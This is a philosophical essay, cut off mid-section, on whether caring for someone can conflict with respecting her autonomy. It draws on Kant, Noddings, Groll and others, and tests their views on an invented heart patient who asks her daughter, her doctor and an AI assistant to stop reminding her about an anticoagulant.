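# Care ethics and relational autonomy: can caring for people and respecting them conflict?

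## What the dispute is about, and one case to test it on

Care ethics is a family of moral theories that begin from the ways people depend on one another. The psychologist Carol Gilligan and the philosopher Nel Noddings set it out in the early 1980s as an alternative to moral theories based on universal rules and individual rights. Relational autonomy is a family of views, developed mostly by feminist philosophers, which hold that people come to govern their own lives through their relations with others. Both bear on the old question of whether someone can care for a person, do her real good, and still wrong her by doing it.

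Philosophers in the tradition of Immanuel Kant hold that caring for people and respecting them often conflict. Many care ethicists doubt this, because they think attentive care already includes listening to the person. The dispute was first about parents, doctors and the state, and it now extends to AI assistants that remind and advise their users.

### Five terms

Care here means concern for a person for her own sake, together with the attentive practice of meeting her needs. A son who notices that his mother has stopped eating lunch, finds out that her dentures hurt and drives her to the dentist is caring for her. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Care Ethics* collects philosophers' competing definitions. Michael Slote identifies care with the motive of empathy. Virginia Held prefers to treat it as a practice and a value, so that people don't overlook the work it involves. Diemut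 Bubeck reserves the word for face-to-face help with needs that a person cannot meet herself, and counts help for people who could manage alone as mere "service". On Bubeck's definition the dispute would hardly arise for capable adults, since reminding a capable woman about her pills would not be care. Daniel Engster defines care more broadly, as whatever we do to help people meet vital needs, keep their basic capabilities and avoid unwanted pain, with or without affection. This report needs a definition about that broad, though it would mean that an AI system could carry out part of the practice whether or not there is any concern behind it.

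Welfare is what is good for a person, which is not always what she wants. A man who wants a cigarette is no better off for smoking it. Darwall (2006), in *The Value of Autonomy and Autonomy of the Will*, gives a less obvious example. People rationally care about the state of the planet long after their deaths, but it is hard to see how events then could benefit them in proportion to how much they care. Darwall therefore ties a person's good to what someone who cared about her would rationally want for her, for her sake. If that is right, other people can judge her welfare, and may sometimes judge it better than she does.

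Respect here means treating a person's standing to decide for herself as a limit on what others may do to her. Darwall gives the example of parents who want their daughter to eat healthy food. When she is small, they may give her protests little or no weight in themselves, though they should consider how unpleasant the meal will be for her. When she visits in middle age, they fail to respect her if they even urge her, despite her protests, to eat her broccoli.

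Autonomy is self-government, or acting on motives and values that are one's own. Two sisters might both become dentists, one because she tried the work and liked it, the other because it never occurred to her that she could disappoint their father. Most people would call the first sister's career more autonomous, although nobody forced either of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) sorts the usual requirements into competence (reasoning, self-control and the like) and authenticity (the desires must in some sense be the person's own). It also distinguishes basic autonomy, a minimal status that most adults have, from an ideal that perhaps nobody reaches. Objections to paternalism rely on the basic kind, which has to be undemanding if it is to protect ordinary people.

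Paternalism is acting for a person's good against her will or without consulting it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin gives three conditions: the act interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, she has not consented, and the only reason for it is a belief that it will do her good. *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will* (Groll 2012) gives a clear enough example, in which a woman secretly pays off a friend's debts without knowing what he would want. Dworkin admits that the condition about interference is the hardest to pin down. For example, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein counts reminders among "nudges", influences that leave every option open, and one could deny that they interfere with anybody. But if the broccoli example is sound, continuing to remind someone who has asked you to stop can still be disrespectful.

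Paternalism can be soft or hard. A soft paternalist would stop a man at a damaged bridge only to find out whether he knows about the damage and means to cross anyway, and would let him go if so. A hard paternalist would sometimes hold him back even then.

### The Kantian charge

The complaint is that a competent adult has the authority to decide matters that are mainly her own, and anyone who overrides her decision for her own good takes over that authority and so wrongs her, even while benefiting her. On this view, knowing more about her welfare is no defence, because the fault is "primarily a failure of respect", as Darwall puts it, rather than a mistake about her welfare.

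Daniel Groll refines the charge in a way that makes it harder to escape. In his example, Bob needs a feeding tube after a stroke but refuses it, understanding that the risk is small and the benefit large. Suppose his doctor considers how much unwanted surgery would distress Bob, adds the value to him of running his own life, concludes that surgery would be bad for him on balance, and leaves him alone. Bob gets what he asked for because he asked for it, but he could still protest that the decision was never the doctor's to make. In Groll's terms, the doctor treated Bob's will as *substantially* decisive, meaning that it was the weightiest consideration in her judgment of what was good for him. She should have treated it as *structurally* decisive, so that his refusal settled the matter without her judging what was good for him.

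Groll compares Bob with a second patient, Carl, who also refuses the tube but is confused, has conspiratorial beliefs about his doctor and does not understand what is at stake. Someone else must decide for Carl, and may properly weigh his wishes as part of what is good for him. Those wishes may even carry enough weight to settle the matter, but they remain one consideration in someone else's decision, whereas Bob's refusal is itself the decision. Much therefore depends on whether a given person is more like Bob or Carl, and on who judges that.

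### Ana's case

Ana, an invented patient, is 68 and has atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder in which clots can form in the heart, travel to the brain and cause a stroke. Her doctor prescribed an anticoagulant, or blood thinner, which makes clots less likely and bleeding more likely. Ana builds chairs, but since she started the anticoagulant, she has stayed out of her workshop for fear of cutting herself with a chisel. She decides to stop taking the drug.

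We assume that her risk of a stroke is 5 in 100 a year without the drug and 2 in 100 with it. If a hundred women in her position take it for a year, about three avoid a stroke because of it, two have one anyway, and ninety-five would not have had one even without it. Over ten years, if the yearly risks stay constant, the chance of at least one stroke is about 40 in 100 without the drug and 18 in 100 with it. A loving daughter would worry about her mother losing a benefit of this size, but a sensible woman might still give it up for something she loves.

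The numbers are realistic. *Optimization of antiplatelet/antithrombotic therapy for secondary stroke prevention* gives an average stroke risk of about 5% a year for patients with the disorder, and a reduction of about two-thirds with warfarin, an older anticoagulant. Ana's fear is reasonable too. Camm (2026), in *Beyond anticoagulation*, puts major bleeding on the newer drugs at 1.5 to 3.5% a year. Some people who know the odds do turn such drugs down. In a trial that *Trends in the prevalence and management of pre-stroke atrial fibrillation* describes, 25% of patients who worked through a computerized decision aid chose to start warfarin, compared with 94% of those who heard a doctor's recommendation. The percentages don't show which group's choices were more truly their own. Buck, Fromings Hill and colleagues (2021) reviewed research on why patients stop treatment in *Reasons for discontinuing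 oral anticoagulation therapy for atrial fibrillation*. They report that one man gave up warfarin because the regular monitoring clashed with his wish to travel while he was well enough. They found no study of how family carers influence such decisions.

A good carer would first look for a way around the conflict. Camm discusses one, a procedure that closes off the pouch of the heart where most of these clots form. Suppose Ana's doctor has gone through this and the other alternatives with her, and none will do.

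Ana now asks her daughter, her doctor and her AI assistant to stop reminding her about the drug. The assistant keeps her calendar, orders her prescriptions and advises her from day to day. She asks for nothing else, and nobody proposes forcing her to take the drug. She uses the same words in each of three versions of the story.

- In version (a) she has thought it through. She knows both risks, has talked them over, has pictured life after a stroke, and would rather have the workshop.
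- In version (b) she is deferring to her husband, who thinks medicine is weakness. She mentions the chairs, and she does miss them, but his opinion settles the matter, as it settles most things in their house.
- In version (c) she has let the assistant decide such things for so long that she no longer weighs them. For years she has approved its suggestions about diet, appointments and doses with a tap. The fear of bleeding is real. She could recite the stroke figures too, but she never sets one against the other.

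Version (b) resembles an earlier, well-known example, Thomas Hill's Deferential Wife, who wears what her husband prefers, moves house for his career and counts her own wishes as less important than his, without apparent regret. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* treats her as a hard case because some influential theories imply that she is autonomous, which many feminists find unbelievable. Version (c) is complicated in a different way, because one of the three helpers contributed to the condition that now casts doubt on Ana's request.

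A medical assessment might not distinguish the versions. *High-Risk Patient Refusals in the Prehospital Setting* lists the four usual criteria of decision-making capacity: understanding the information, applying it to one's own situation, reasoning with it and expressing a choice. Ana clearly meets them in version (a) and probably in version (b). Version (c) is more doubtful, because an assessor could mistake an ability she has stopped using for one she has lost. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which applies in England and Wales, a doctor must presume that she has capacity until someone establishes otherwise, and may not infer that she lacks it merely because her decision is unwise.

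### Two simple helpers

A helper who looks only at Ana's welfare would weigh the lost hours in the workshop, the irritation of the reminders, and even the good it does Ana to run her own life against three strokes in a hundred. In version (a), she could decide either to continue the reminders or to stop them. If she stopped, a worse blood-pressure reading in the spring could lead her to start again without a word to Ana. In version (b), she would see the husband as an obstacle and send the reminders when he is out. In version (c), her quickest option would be to use the assistant to put the pill back into the morning routine, since Ana will probably tap "yes". She would have little reason to hesitate, provided that this works and does Ana no harm in the long run.

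If a helper looks only at Ana's will, she stops the reminders in all three versions without further thought. That seems right in version (a). In version (b) the helper may in effect be taking instructions from the husband, and in version (c) she acts on a wish that Ana has hardly examined. She has no way to notice these differences, because she responds only to the request, which is the same in every version.

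Few Kantians or care ethicists would defend either helper, but the two are useful because they show what each side has to avoid. Groll remarks that Bob's doctor may try to change his mind, so respect does not require silence from the start. One frank conversation before Ana decides differs from a daily message after she has asked for quiet. A care ethicist would want the daughter to ask what the workshop means to her mother before thinking about pills.

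### What would dissolve the charge, and what would only move it

The Kantian's charge fails if good care never recommends what respect forbids. We can test this by taking a care theorist's own account of good care and asking whether, on that account, the daughter, the doctor or the assistant should override Ana's authority to decide in any version of the case.

An account of care can pass this test in two ways that should not count. First, it may recommend restraint only because the risk happens to be low. Suppose Ana's risk without the drug were 20 in 100 instead of 5, and version (a) were otherwise unchanged, with Ana informed and still resolved. If the good carer would now resume the reminders, she held back earlier only because the risk was low. She is then in the same position as Bob's doctor, who left him alone because that was best for him. Second, whenever a helper goes too far, a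 theorist can reply that this was not real care. That may be true, but the reply is worth something only if the helper could have worked it out beforehand from the theorist's account of care, while she still believed she was doing Ana good.

The charge relocates if the care theorist has a good answer about the reminders themselves, but someone else's view of Ana's good still replaces her own at another step. It would stay where it was if good care recommends reminding Ana in version (a) after all. Moving the conflict can be progress, but it isn't always. A daughter who stops nagging but keeps the right to judge which of her mother's wishes are genuine has kept the greater of her two powers.

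The conflict could return in at least four places. One is the definition of Ana's need. The reminders help her if she needs to avoid a stroke, but get in the way if she needs her workshop. By paying patient attention, her daughter will learn a lot about both needs, but not which of the two women has the final say when they disagree.

It could return when someone judges whether the choice is really Ana's. In versions (b) and (c), that person might be tempted to treat her as Groll's surrogate treats Carl, with her refusal as one consideration among several. Khader (2020), in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, argues that if autonomy partly consists in freedom from oppressive conditions, then oppressed people become appropriate targets of paternalism. On that view, the husband's pressure on Ana would justify her daughter in pressuring her too.

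Ana's acceptance is also open to interpretation. If her daughter silently sets the pill beside the coffee and Ana swallows it, Ana may be grateful or tired of arguing. Some care theorists, including Eva Feder Kittay, hold that help becomes care only when the person takes it up, so whoever interprets Ana's response also decides whether any care took place.

Finally, someone has to answer for a mistake. If the reminders stop in version (a) and Ana has a stroke, the decision was hers, and so is most of the responsibility. If her daughter concludes in version (b) that the choice was not really Ana's, keeps up the reminders, and Ana then bleeds badly at her workbench, the daughter has to answer for that. People who expect the blame, including doctors, tend to want the final say. With the assistant, it is hard to say who would answer for a mistake, since the software cannot answer to Ana for anything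 and the people who built it have never met her.

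## 1797: Kant on duties of love and duties of respect

In 1797, in *The Metaphysic of Ethics* (now usually called *The Metaphysics of Morals*), Kant divided people's ethical duties to one another into duties of love and duties of respect. The division appears in the Doctrine of Virtue, the part of the book about duties that nobody may force another person to fulfil. The division was new. Bacin (2013), in *Kant on the Relation between Duties of Love and Duties of Respect*, points out that earlier moral philosophers sorted duties to others into justice, which belonged to law, and benevolence, which covered everything else. Kant had done the same in his lectures. A philosopher with only those two categories could criticise unwelcome help as a breach of someone's legal rights or as a poor sort of kindness, but not as a violation of a separate ethical duty of respect.

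### What each duty requires

Kant thinks that nobody can come to feel something because duty demands it, so the duties of love and respect require maxims, his word for the principles on which a person acts, rather than feelings. The maxim of love is a benevolence that leads to actual help. I make other people's ends my own, provided that those ends are not immoral. The maxim of respect is to limit my self-esteem by another person's dignity, a worth that has no price and that nothing could replace. Above all, I may not reduce her to a mere means to my ends. I owe both love and respect even to a neighbour whom I find tedious with some reason.

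The two duties differ in their effect on the recipient. If I help you, I put you under an obligation to be grateful, because you had no claim on my help. If I refrain from mocking you, I have only done what I owed you, so you owe me nothing. Kant adds that nobody can ever fully return a kindness, since the benefactor will always have been kind first. He considers neglecting to help a mere lack of virtue, but failing to show respect a vice. Duties of love also leave a good deal of room to choose whom to help and how much, while duties of respect leave very little room for choice.

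Some scholars doubt that love and respect are separate principles. Robert Johnson has argued that what Kant calls love is only respect as it applies to helping people. If so, love could never recommend what respect forbids, and a Kantian would have to describe paternalism as one duty badly performed. Fahmy (2010), in *Kantian Practical Love*, rejects this view, partly because it cannot explain why people owe gratitude for help but not for respect. She also rejects the view that love is just a policy of doing helpful things. On her reading, Kant requires people to work at becoming benevolent, so that they want to help. That would bring Kant's idea of love fairly close to care, which also combines concern with practice.

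Kant's duties of respect are all prohibitions, and he lists three vices that violate them: arrogance, spreading damaging reports about people, and ridicule. He discusses unwanted help under duties of love instead.

### Helping people by their own idea of happiness

The main passage, at 6:454 in the standard German edition, belongs to a set of hard cases. Kant imagines a master who uses a legal power to take away someone's freedom, then looks after him like a parent, according to the master's own notion of what will make him happy. Kant asks whether this master is a benefactor and answers with a general rule. Baron and Fahmy quote it in Mary Gregor's translation in *Beneficence and Other Duties of Love in The Metaphysics of Morals*: "I can benefit him only in accordance with his concepts of happiness." The only exceptions are young children and the insane. In J. W. Semple's looser Victorian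 translation, Kant likewise denies that there is any kindness in thrusting a present on someone against his will.

This is a stronger claim than the Kantian charge, which allows that the paternalist may do real good. Kant can deny the benefit because he ties happiness closely to the individual's own wishes. Baron and Fahmy find his definition obscure, since he sometimes means the satisfaction of a person's inclinations and sometimes a lasting contentment with her condition, but in either case happiness depends on her particular preferences and aims. Welfare is different, because if the pills spare Ana a stroke, it is natural to say that they did her good, whatever she thought of them. One could therefore complain that Kant wins the argument by definition. Later Kantians such as Darwall avoid this complaint by granting that paternalism can benefit the person.

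Kant qualifies the rule in a second passage, at 6:388. Baron and Fahmy quote its first half, about the people one helps: "It is for them to decide what they count as belonging to their happiness." But Kant also allows the helper to refuse them things he doesn't believe will make them happy, as long as they have no right to demand those things from him. So the helper has some say over which of another person's ends he will serve, but no authority to replace them with different ones. Suppose a man asks his brother for money to buy a motorcycle. The brother may refuse if he thinks the man will regret it. But he may not buy the man a sensible car instead and call that beneficence, or hide the keys if the man gets the motorcycle anyway.

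Kant also thinks that we may not make it our business to improve other people. He says that each of us has a duty to pursue our own perfection and other people's happiness, and that we cannot swap these for our own happiness and other people's perfection. A person's perfection consists in being able to set her own ends by her own idea of duty, which only she can do. Baron and Fahmy think this leaves room for friends to help, provided that she takes charge of the process.

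Kant thinks that accepting money, even when it is welcome, humbles a poor man in his own eyes, because his welfare then depends on someone else's generosity. The giver should therefore act as though he were only paying what he owed, or doing a slight favour. If he is rich, he should behave as if the other man honoured him by accepting or, better still, give in secret. A rich giver may in fact owe the money. Kant remarks that the rich can usually afford to give only because unjust government has favoured them, and he wonders whether their gifts deserve the name of beneficence.

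Kant's advice to give secretly is in tension with his rule about happiness. Secrecy spares the recipient's pride, but it also prevents him from declining. This is why the woman in Groll's example who secretly pays off a friend's debts is paternalistic. Kant's advice seems safe only where the giver knows that the gift is welcome, so a daughter who quietly puts the pill beside her mother's coffee could not appeal to it.

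### Attraction and repulsion

Kant compares love and respect to the forces that act between bodies. Love requires people to come closer to one another, while respect requires them to keep their distance. Borrowing an image from the poet Albrecht von Haller, he says that if either force failed, nothingness would swallow the whole moral world like a drop of water.

Kant doesn't explain why. Sanchez Borboa (2023), in *Kant and the Balance of Moral Forces*, finds the missing argument in Kant's physics, where Kant asks what matter must be like to fill space. If matter only repelled, its parts would fly off without limit, and no region would contain any definite amount of it. If matter only attracted, all of it would fall together into a single point, and space would again be empty. Matter does fill space, so it must have both forces.

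For the moral version, Sanchez Borboa defines distance in terms of people's ends. I am closer to you the more of your permissible ends I have adopted because they are yours. He then removes one force at a time.

1. Two people have respect and no love. They never cheat or belittle each other, and if a fire threatens both their houses, they may well fight it together. But neither ever takes up an aim because it matters to the other, and duty has no power to make them do so. They drift apart into two isolated lives.
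2. Two people have love and no respect. Each adopts the other's aims without limit, and duty has no power to make either of them hold back. They will let themselves be used, and will use willing third parties, for the other's sake. Nothing marks where one person's life stops and the other's begins.
3. People can have an obligation only if they are capable of acting on it. The first pair could have no obligation to help each other, and the second pair none to keep within bounds. Neither pair could treat each other fully as ends, so a moral community needs both love and respect.

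A world where nobody helps anybody is conceivable, though Kant thinks no rational person could will it. By contrast, Sanchez Borboa argues that a world of pure love is not even coherent as a universal law, because it would permit people to treat one another as mere means, much as a law permitting false promises would.

The argument is a plausible account of why people need both love and respect, but it is less useful against paternalism than it first appears. The selfless lovers serve each other's aims as the other sees them, and they have no standpoint of their own from which to refuse. A paternalist usually does have one. If Ana's daughter replaces her mother's aim with a better one, she hasn't come too close in Sanchez Borboa's sense, because she has stopped sharing Ana's ends. Kant's rule about happiness is a more direct objection to what she does than his analogy with physical attraction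 and repulsion.

### Friendship

Kant applies the comparison to friendship at 6:469 and 6:470. He defines perfect friendship as the union of two people through equal mutual love and respect, and explains why hardly anyone achieves it. Friends cannot measure whether their love and respect are in proportion, and if one of them grows more ardent, he may fear that he is losing the other's respect as a result. Kant concludes that even the best of friends should not become too familiar.

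Two of Kant's examples come close to Ana's case. He says a friend has a duty to point out the other's faults, because this is for the other's good and so is an act of love. But the other takes it as a sign that his friend thinks less of him, and even the sense of being watched and judged feels close to an insult.

Kant's other example is help in need. Everyone would like a friend who can be relied on, but a man who accepts a benefit from his friend drops a step below him. They may still be equal in love but no longer in respect. Kant concludes that each should try to carry his own troubles, and even hide them, while remaining confident that the other would help if needed. Many readers will find this bleak, because it suggests that accepting help always lowers a person's standing somewhat, even between people who love each other. A care ethicist would probably reply that people who depend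 on one another from infancy need an idea of standing that makes it less easy to lose.

### Do the two forces really oppose each other?

In a paper that Sanchez Borboa discusses at length, Marcia Baron says that Kant's comparison with physics "takes a good point too far". She doubts that love and respect pull people in opposite directions, and thinks Kant exaggerates how much distance people need to respect each other's freedom. She also thinks that love needs respect to keep it from becoming paternalistic or invasive, while respect can do without love, except perhaps to keep it from becoming aloof.

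An everyday example from Sanchez Borboa gives Baron some support. An academic has found a good job while a colleague is still looking. She could boast about it, which would be disrespectful. She could say nothing and let him hear it from somebody else, which would not wrong him but would be a little cold. Or she could tell him herself, kindly, and admit how much luck was involved. Telling him this way would show more love than keeping silent, and no less respect.

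Bacin goes further and denies that Kant saw any tension. He stresses a sentence just before the comparison, where Kant says that the moral law always unites love and respect in one duty, with one leading and the other accompanying it. On Bacin's reading, both serve the end of other people's happiness. Love does this directly, by taking up a particular person's aims, while respect does it indirectly, because if I recognise someone as a moral being with ends of her own, I cannot be indifferent to whether she achieves them. He takes the "distance" in the comparison to be only the difference between recognising a person and actively sharing her ends.

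On Bacin's reading, the duty to help presupposes respect, because promoting someone's happiness makes sense as a duty only if one has first recognised her as an equal. A helper who overrode Ana for the sake of her happiness would be ignoring the recognition on which the duty to help her depends. Kant can sound like Bob's doctor, who leaves Bob alone because on balance that is best for him, but on this reading he doesn't value respect only as a way of making people happier. If he did, a helper could set it aside whenever it failed to do so.

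The language of forces still has some merit, because two forces can balance only if each prevents what the other would do alone. In that sense they oppose each other even when nothing moves. A tent stands because its poles push the cloth up while its ropes pull it down. Sanchez Borboa agrees with Baron that love and respect do not pull in opposite directions, if pulling in opposite directions would mean that more of one leaves less of the other. Physical forces don't behave that way either. As two bodies approach, the attraction between them grows, but they do not repel each other any less. The important point for him is that love and respect together hold up something stable.

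This saves the comparison by dropping the idea that a person must trade respect for love, which is much of what a care ethicist would ask for. But love and respect can still give someone reasons to do different things on a given occasion. In Kant's own example, love gives a friend a reason to mention the drinking, and respect gives him a reason not to. He still has to decide whether to mention it, though tact will help with how he says it.

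### What Kant would tell Ana's daughter

In version (a), where Ana has thought the matter through, Kant would tell her daughter to stop the reminders. Ana has decided that the workshop matters more to her happiness than a lower risk of stroke, and that decision is hers to make. Daily messages about the pill would therefore not be acts of love, and Ana would owe no gratitude for them. The same reasoning would apply however high the risk was. Her daughter could still speak her mind once, as a friend should.

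The permission to refuse help would not cover the reminders, because Ana is asking her daughter to stop doing something. It would cover much else, though. The daughter might drive Ana to the timber yard every month, for example, and she could stop if she decided that making chairs without the drug would not make her mother happy. Ana presumably has no right to the lifts, but if she can't get there any other way, losing them could put more pressure on her than any number of messages. Nothing in the passage at 6:388 rules this out, so a daughter could follow Kant's rule about forced gifts and still get her way.

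Versions (b) and (c) are harder for Kant. He holds that nobody may dispose of her own dignity, so he would probably say that a wife who lets her husband's opinion settle everything is failing in a duty to herself. Her perfection is her own task, though, so her daughter may encourage her but may not take over. In version (c), Ana is neither a child nor insane, and Kant names no third exception for a capable adult who has got out of the habit of deciding. He would respect the request in all three versions, but he has no way to ask whether the idea of happiness behind it is Ana's own or one she has taken over from her husband. He also doesn't say who may judge that an adult belongs with the exceptions, and that judgment determines whether the daughter must follow Ana's idea of happiness or may follow her own.

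## 1982 to 1995: care ethics and the complaint that it is paternalistic

Kant tells a helper to follow the other person's idea of happiness, but he says little about how to find out what that idea is. The early care ethicists made finding out a central concern. They thought that someone who listens closely enough to another person will not force an unwanted good on her, and that moral rules are a poor substitute for listening. Their critics pointed out that people with power over others have often sincerely believed they were caring for them.

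### What Gilligan and Noddings objected to

Gilligan criticized the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, her mentor at Harvard, who ranked people's moral thinking by how far it relied on universal principles. Girls scored lower than boys on his scale, and Gilligan's *In a Different Voice* (1982) argues that the scale was at fault. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells her best-known example, in which two children consider whether a man named Heinz should steal an overpriced drug to save his sick wife. Jake treats the question like a math problem and concludes that Heinz should steal the drug because life outranks property. Amy worries that Heinz would go to prison and leave his wife in trouble again, and she expects the druggist to help once somebody explains the situation to him. Gilligan thought that Amy was reasoning well, but about how to keep people connected rather than whose right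 came first.

The story leaves out whether Heinz's wife wants the drug, and both children seem to assume she does. Someone can be concerned about relationships and still not ask her.

Noddings (1984), a philosopher of education, attacked principles more directly. In *Caring*, she complains that every principle has exceptions, and that people who pride themselves on a principle easily come to look down on those who don't share it. She also rejects the idea that a moral judgment must hold for everyone in similar circumstances, because circumstances are so rarely similar enough. She says that many women faced with an invented dilemma ask for more information, and would like to talk to the people involved and see their faces. She bases ethics on people's memories of caring and being cared for, and on their wish to remain in such relations.

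This is a problem for someone like Ana. Noddings declines to treat principles such as "a competent adult's refusal settles the matter" as absolute. If anything in her theory protects Ana from an overbearing daughter, it has to be the way the daughter cares.

### How caring works, step by step

Noddings calls the person who gives care the one-caring and the person who receives it the cared-for. Caring begins with what she calls engrossment, in which the one-caring takes in the other person's view of things. She distinguishes this from putting oneself in someone else's shoes, which she considers projection. She describes a lunch with a colleague she had little professional respect for. He talked about his treatment in the wartime navy and how it had made him want to teach, and she found herself looking at the scene as if through his eyes. She knew she would have behaved differently, and her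 opinion of his work stayed the same, but she could never again be indifferent to him.

Her example of how this goes wrong is a teacher who loves mathematics and has a pupil who hates it. The teacher decides that the boy will do better once he learns to love the subject too, so she tries to change his attitude. Research shows that pupils do better at subjects they enjoy, but she has never asked what it is like to hate mathematics. If she had, she would have started from his boredom and fear, and helped him look for a reason of his own to learn it, or to reject it honestly.

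Motivational displacement comes next. The one-caring's energy begins to flow towards the other person, so that she feels she must act for him much as she would for herself. But Noddings writes that the energy flows "perhaps, although not necessarily, toward his ends." The one-caring remains responsible for what she does, and may want what is good for him without sharing his aims.

The carer then acts or deliberately refrains. A mother whose grown son has left home in anger may care for him by letting him work it out alone. Since no rule determines the right act, Noddings gives outsiders only two rough signs of caring: the act helped or was likely to help, and the carer adapts what she does to the person and the occasion. Even these signs can mislead. Noddings imagines cheerfully paying a poor family's back rent and buying their food while the husband and wife long to be independent. She asks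 whether she is caring for them or only seeming to.

She also warns against turning too soon from the person to the problem. Some planning is necessary, but a doctor who starts thinking about "non-adherence" is no longer thinking about Ana. Finally, Noddings thinks a relation is caring only if the cared-for shows in some way that he has received the care. Later writers disputed this requirement.

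### Needs that people express and needs that others infer

Two decades later, Noddings (2005) clarified the conflict between helper and helped by distinguishing two kinds of need in *Identifying and responding to needs in education*. An expressed need comes from the person who has it, in words or behaviour, while an inferred need comes from someone else. For example, a teenager says he needs to learn a craft, but his parents think he needs the mathematics that will get him into college. Noddings recommends neither the authoritarian carer, who always insists on the needs she has inferred, nor the permissive one, who gives way whenever someone challenges them.

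She offers four tests for deciding when to treat a want as a need:

1. The want has lasted for some time, or is intense.
2. It serves a good end, or at least a harmless one, that would be hard to reach otherwise.
3. The people asked are able to grant it.
4. The person is willing to do her share towards it.

If the carer still can't agree, perhaps because she thinks what the other person wants is harmful, she should refuse in a way that preserves the relation and then help with the hurt her refusal causes.

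The tests work well for Noddings's example of a child who wants a new bicycle, but they fit Ana's case less well. Her wish for the reminders to stop has held steady, her helpers can easily grant it, and she is ready to bear the risk. But her daughter could dispute whether the wish passes the second test. Making chairs is harmless, but giving up the drug to make them is dangerous, and Noddings doesn't say how to judge a harmless end pursued by risky means. A Kantian would object that Ana shouldn't have to show a need at all, because the tests suit requests for help and she is asking her daughter to leave her alone about something that is hers to decide.

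The distinction between expressed and inferred needs is also less firm than it looks. Noddings says that people can express needs they hide, sometimes even from themselves. She quotes an eleven-year-old who behaved badly at school so that teachers who noticed her bruises would think she deserved them. Any decent teacher would look for the reason for that behaviour. But Ana's daughter could use the same reasoning to interpret her mother's request for silence as a hidden plea for reassurance, and so count her own guess as a need her mother had expressed.

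In *The possible complementarity of paternalism and the ethics of care*, Sakamoto (2022) discusses a similar difficulty in the work of the Japanese legal theorist Nakamura, who contrasts care that imposes the carer's values with care that indulges every passing wish. Nakamura thinks good care responds to what the person truly seeks, but someone still has to decide what that is. Sakamoto suggests that an adult can respect a child's autonomy by acknowledging what the child wants, even if the adult then does something else. That may be enough for a six-year-old who refuses to go to school, but Ana has asked for more than acknowledgement.

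### The first answer to the Kantian charge

Early care ethicists answered the charge by arguing that a paternalist has not cared well. To impose his own idea of someone's good, he must have failed to take in hers. If he had attended to her properly, her aims would have moved him and he would not have wanted to override them.

In *Caring in education*, Noddings discusses Thomas Gradgrind, the father in Dickens's *Hard Times* who loves his daughter Louisa and forbids her fairy tales. She allows that he cared in one sense, since he was devoted to what he thought best for her. But he had no caring relation with her until it was too late, because he based everything he did on his own idea of what she should become. This account is better than saying after the event that anyone who goes too far never really cared, because Gradgrind could have noticed years earlier that he had never asked Louisa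 what she wondered about.

The answer is weaker against a helper who has listened. Suppose Ana's daughter spends an afternoon in the workshop, understands what the chairs mean to her mother and feels the loss almost as her own. She might still think the drug is worth it. Noddings says that a carer need not approve of what the other person wants and may try to lead him to better values. Kant thought that nobody could have a duty to make another person morally perfect. Noddings disagrees, because she thinks people help to make one another good or bad and so share the responsibility.

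Noddings would probably still tell the daughter to stop the reminders in version (a), where Ana has thought the matter through, because daily nagging would damage their relationship. But this reason would be weaker if Ana were unusually forgiving, so the daughter's restraint, like that of Bob's doctor, would depend on what seemed best on balance.

A sincere carer may also be wrong about what she has received from the other person. Noddings raises this problem herself in *Caring* and says her whole project depends on the answer. She replies that receiving another person is a matter of feeling and involves no claim to knowledge. If I have a sudden pain in my mouth and call it toothache, I may later decide it was neuralgia, but I was not wrong that it hurt. Noddings thinks carers' mistakes likewise arise when they move from feeling something to assessing it.

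The comparison with pain doesn't help Noddings much. My pain is mine whatever caused it, but when I listen to Ana, I am supposed to be feeling what she feels. I can be certain that I feel dread and still be wrong that Ana feels it. In any case, the decision about the reminders depends on the assessment, which Noddings admits can go wrong.

Noddings is franker about this in a later paper, *The caring relation in teaching* (2012). She says that people are too quick to tell others they know how they feel, and that even a carer who avoids projecting her own feelings often doesn't know the other person well enough to read him accurately. She recommends asking questions and thinking about the replies. She also revises the golden rule to say that we should treat others as they would like us to treat them. This is close to Kant's rule about happiness, although she asks us to follow it only "as nearly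 as possible".

### Unequal relations

Noddings's main examples were mothers with infants and teachers with pupils. Sarah Lucia Hoagland objected in 1990 that such unequal relations are a poor model for ethics. Van der Weele (2021), in *Four Paradigm Cases of Dependency in Care Relations*, names her among the critics who thought Noddings made caring look like a natural response to a helpless infant. A mother has to decide what her baby needs. A theorist who generalises from her will treat adults who can speak for themselves as exceptions to the normal case, in which one person judges on another's behalf.

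Noddings had seen the inequality but was not much troubled by it. She agrees with the philosopher Martin Buber that a therapist or teacher must see the situation from both sides, while the patient or pupil needs to see it only from his own. She regards this as generous, because it frees the pupil to get on with his projects. She also says that in equal relations between adults, the two people regularly change places. This meets part of Hoagland's objection. Ana once decided what her daughter ate, so each of them knows what it is like to be on the other side, but Ana and her doctor will never change places.

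Anita Silvers, a philosopher who wrote on disability, pressed the point further in 1995. As van der Weele reports, she argued that the structure of helping relationships tends to marginalize the person being helped, even if the helper is kind. She said disabled people have to present themselves as incompetent to get help that is theirs by right, and "submissiveness remains the price of good treatment." The disability movement had been making a related case about institutions. Mike Oliver argued in 1989 that social policy creates much of the dependency that others attribute to impairment. On this view, a man who can't climb the town hall steps needs a ramp, and offering him a carer instead makes him dependent.

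Noddings wants carers to watch how the other person responds, which is their best evidence. If Silvers is right, that evidence is unreliable, because someone who depends on a helper's goodwill has a motive to seem grateful. Noddings partly concedes this. Bennett (2023), in *Degrees of Care*, quotes passages in which Noddings says that a person may behave as one cared for without feeling cared for, sometimes out of a kind of heroism. The carer may be unable to tell the difference.

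van der Weele thinks that Silvers's argument has limits. It sets dependence against autonomy, and so does little for people with profound intellectual disabilities, who will always need others to act for them. It may also add to the stigma of needing help, and it says little about carers whom others exploit. These are fair criticisms of a general theory of dependence, but they don't rescue the inference from a smile to good care. Later writers on disability have accepted more of care ethics than Silvers did.

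### Colonial rule as care

Narayan (1995), in *Colonialism and Its Others*, extended the objection from single relationships to empires. By 1914 Europe held about 85 per cent of the earth's land as colonies or other dependencies, and Narayan asks how so many ordinary people came to see this as a duty. Part of her answer is that they thought of it as care. Colonisers described forced conversion as a benefit to the souls of the converted, and colonial labour as training in good habits. They saw the people they ruled as children who needed guidance. Narayan argues that talk of care served mainly to make domination acceptable to those who carried it out, though she doesn't deny the economic motives.

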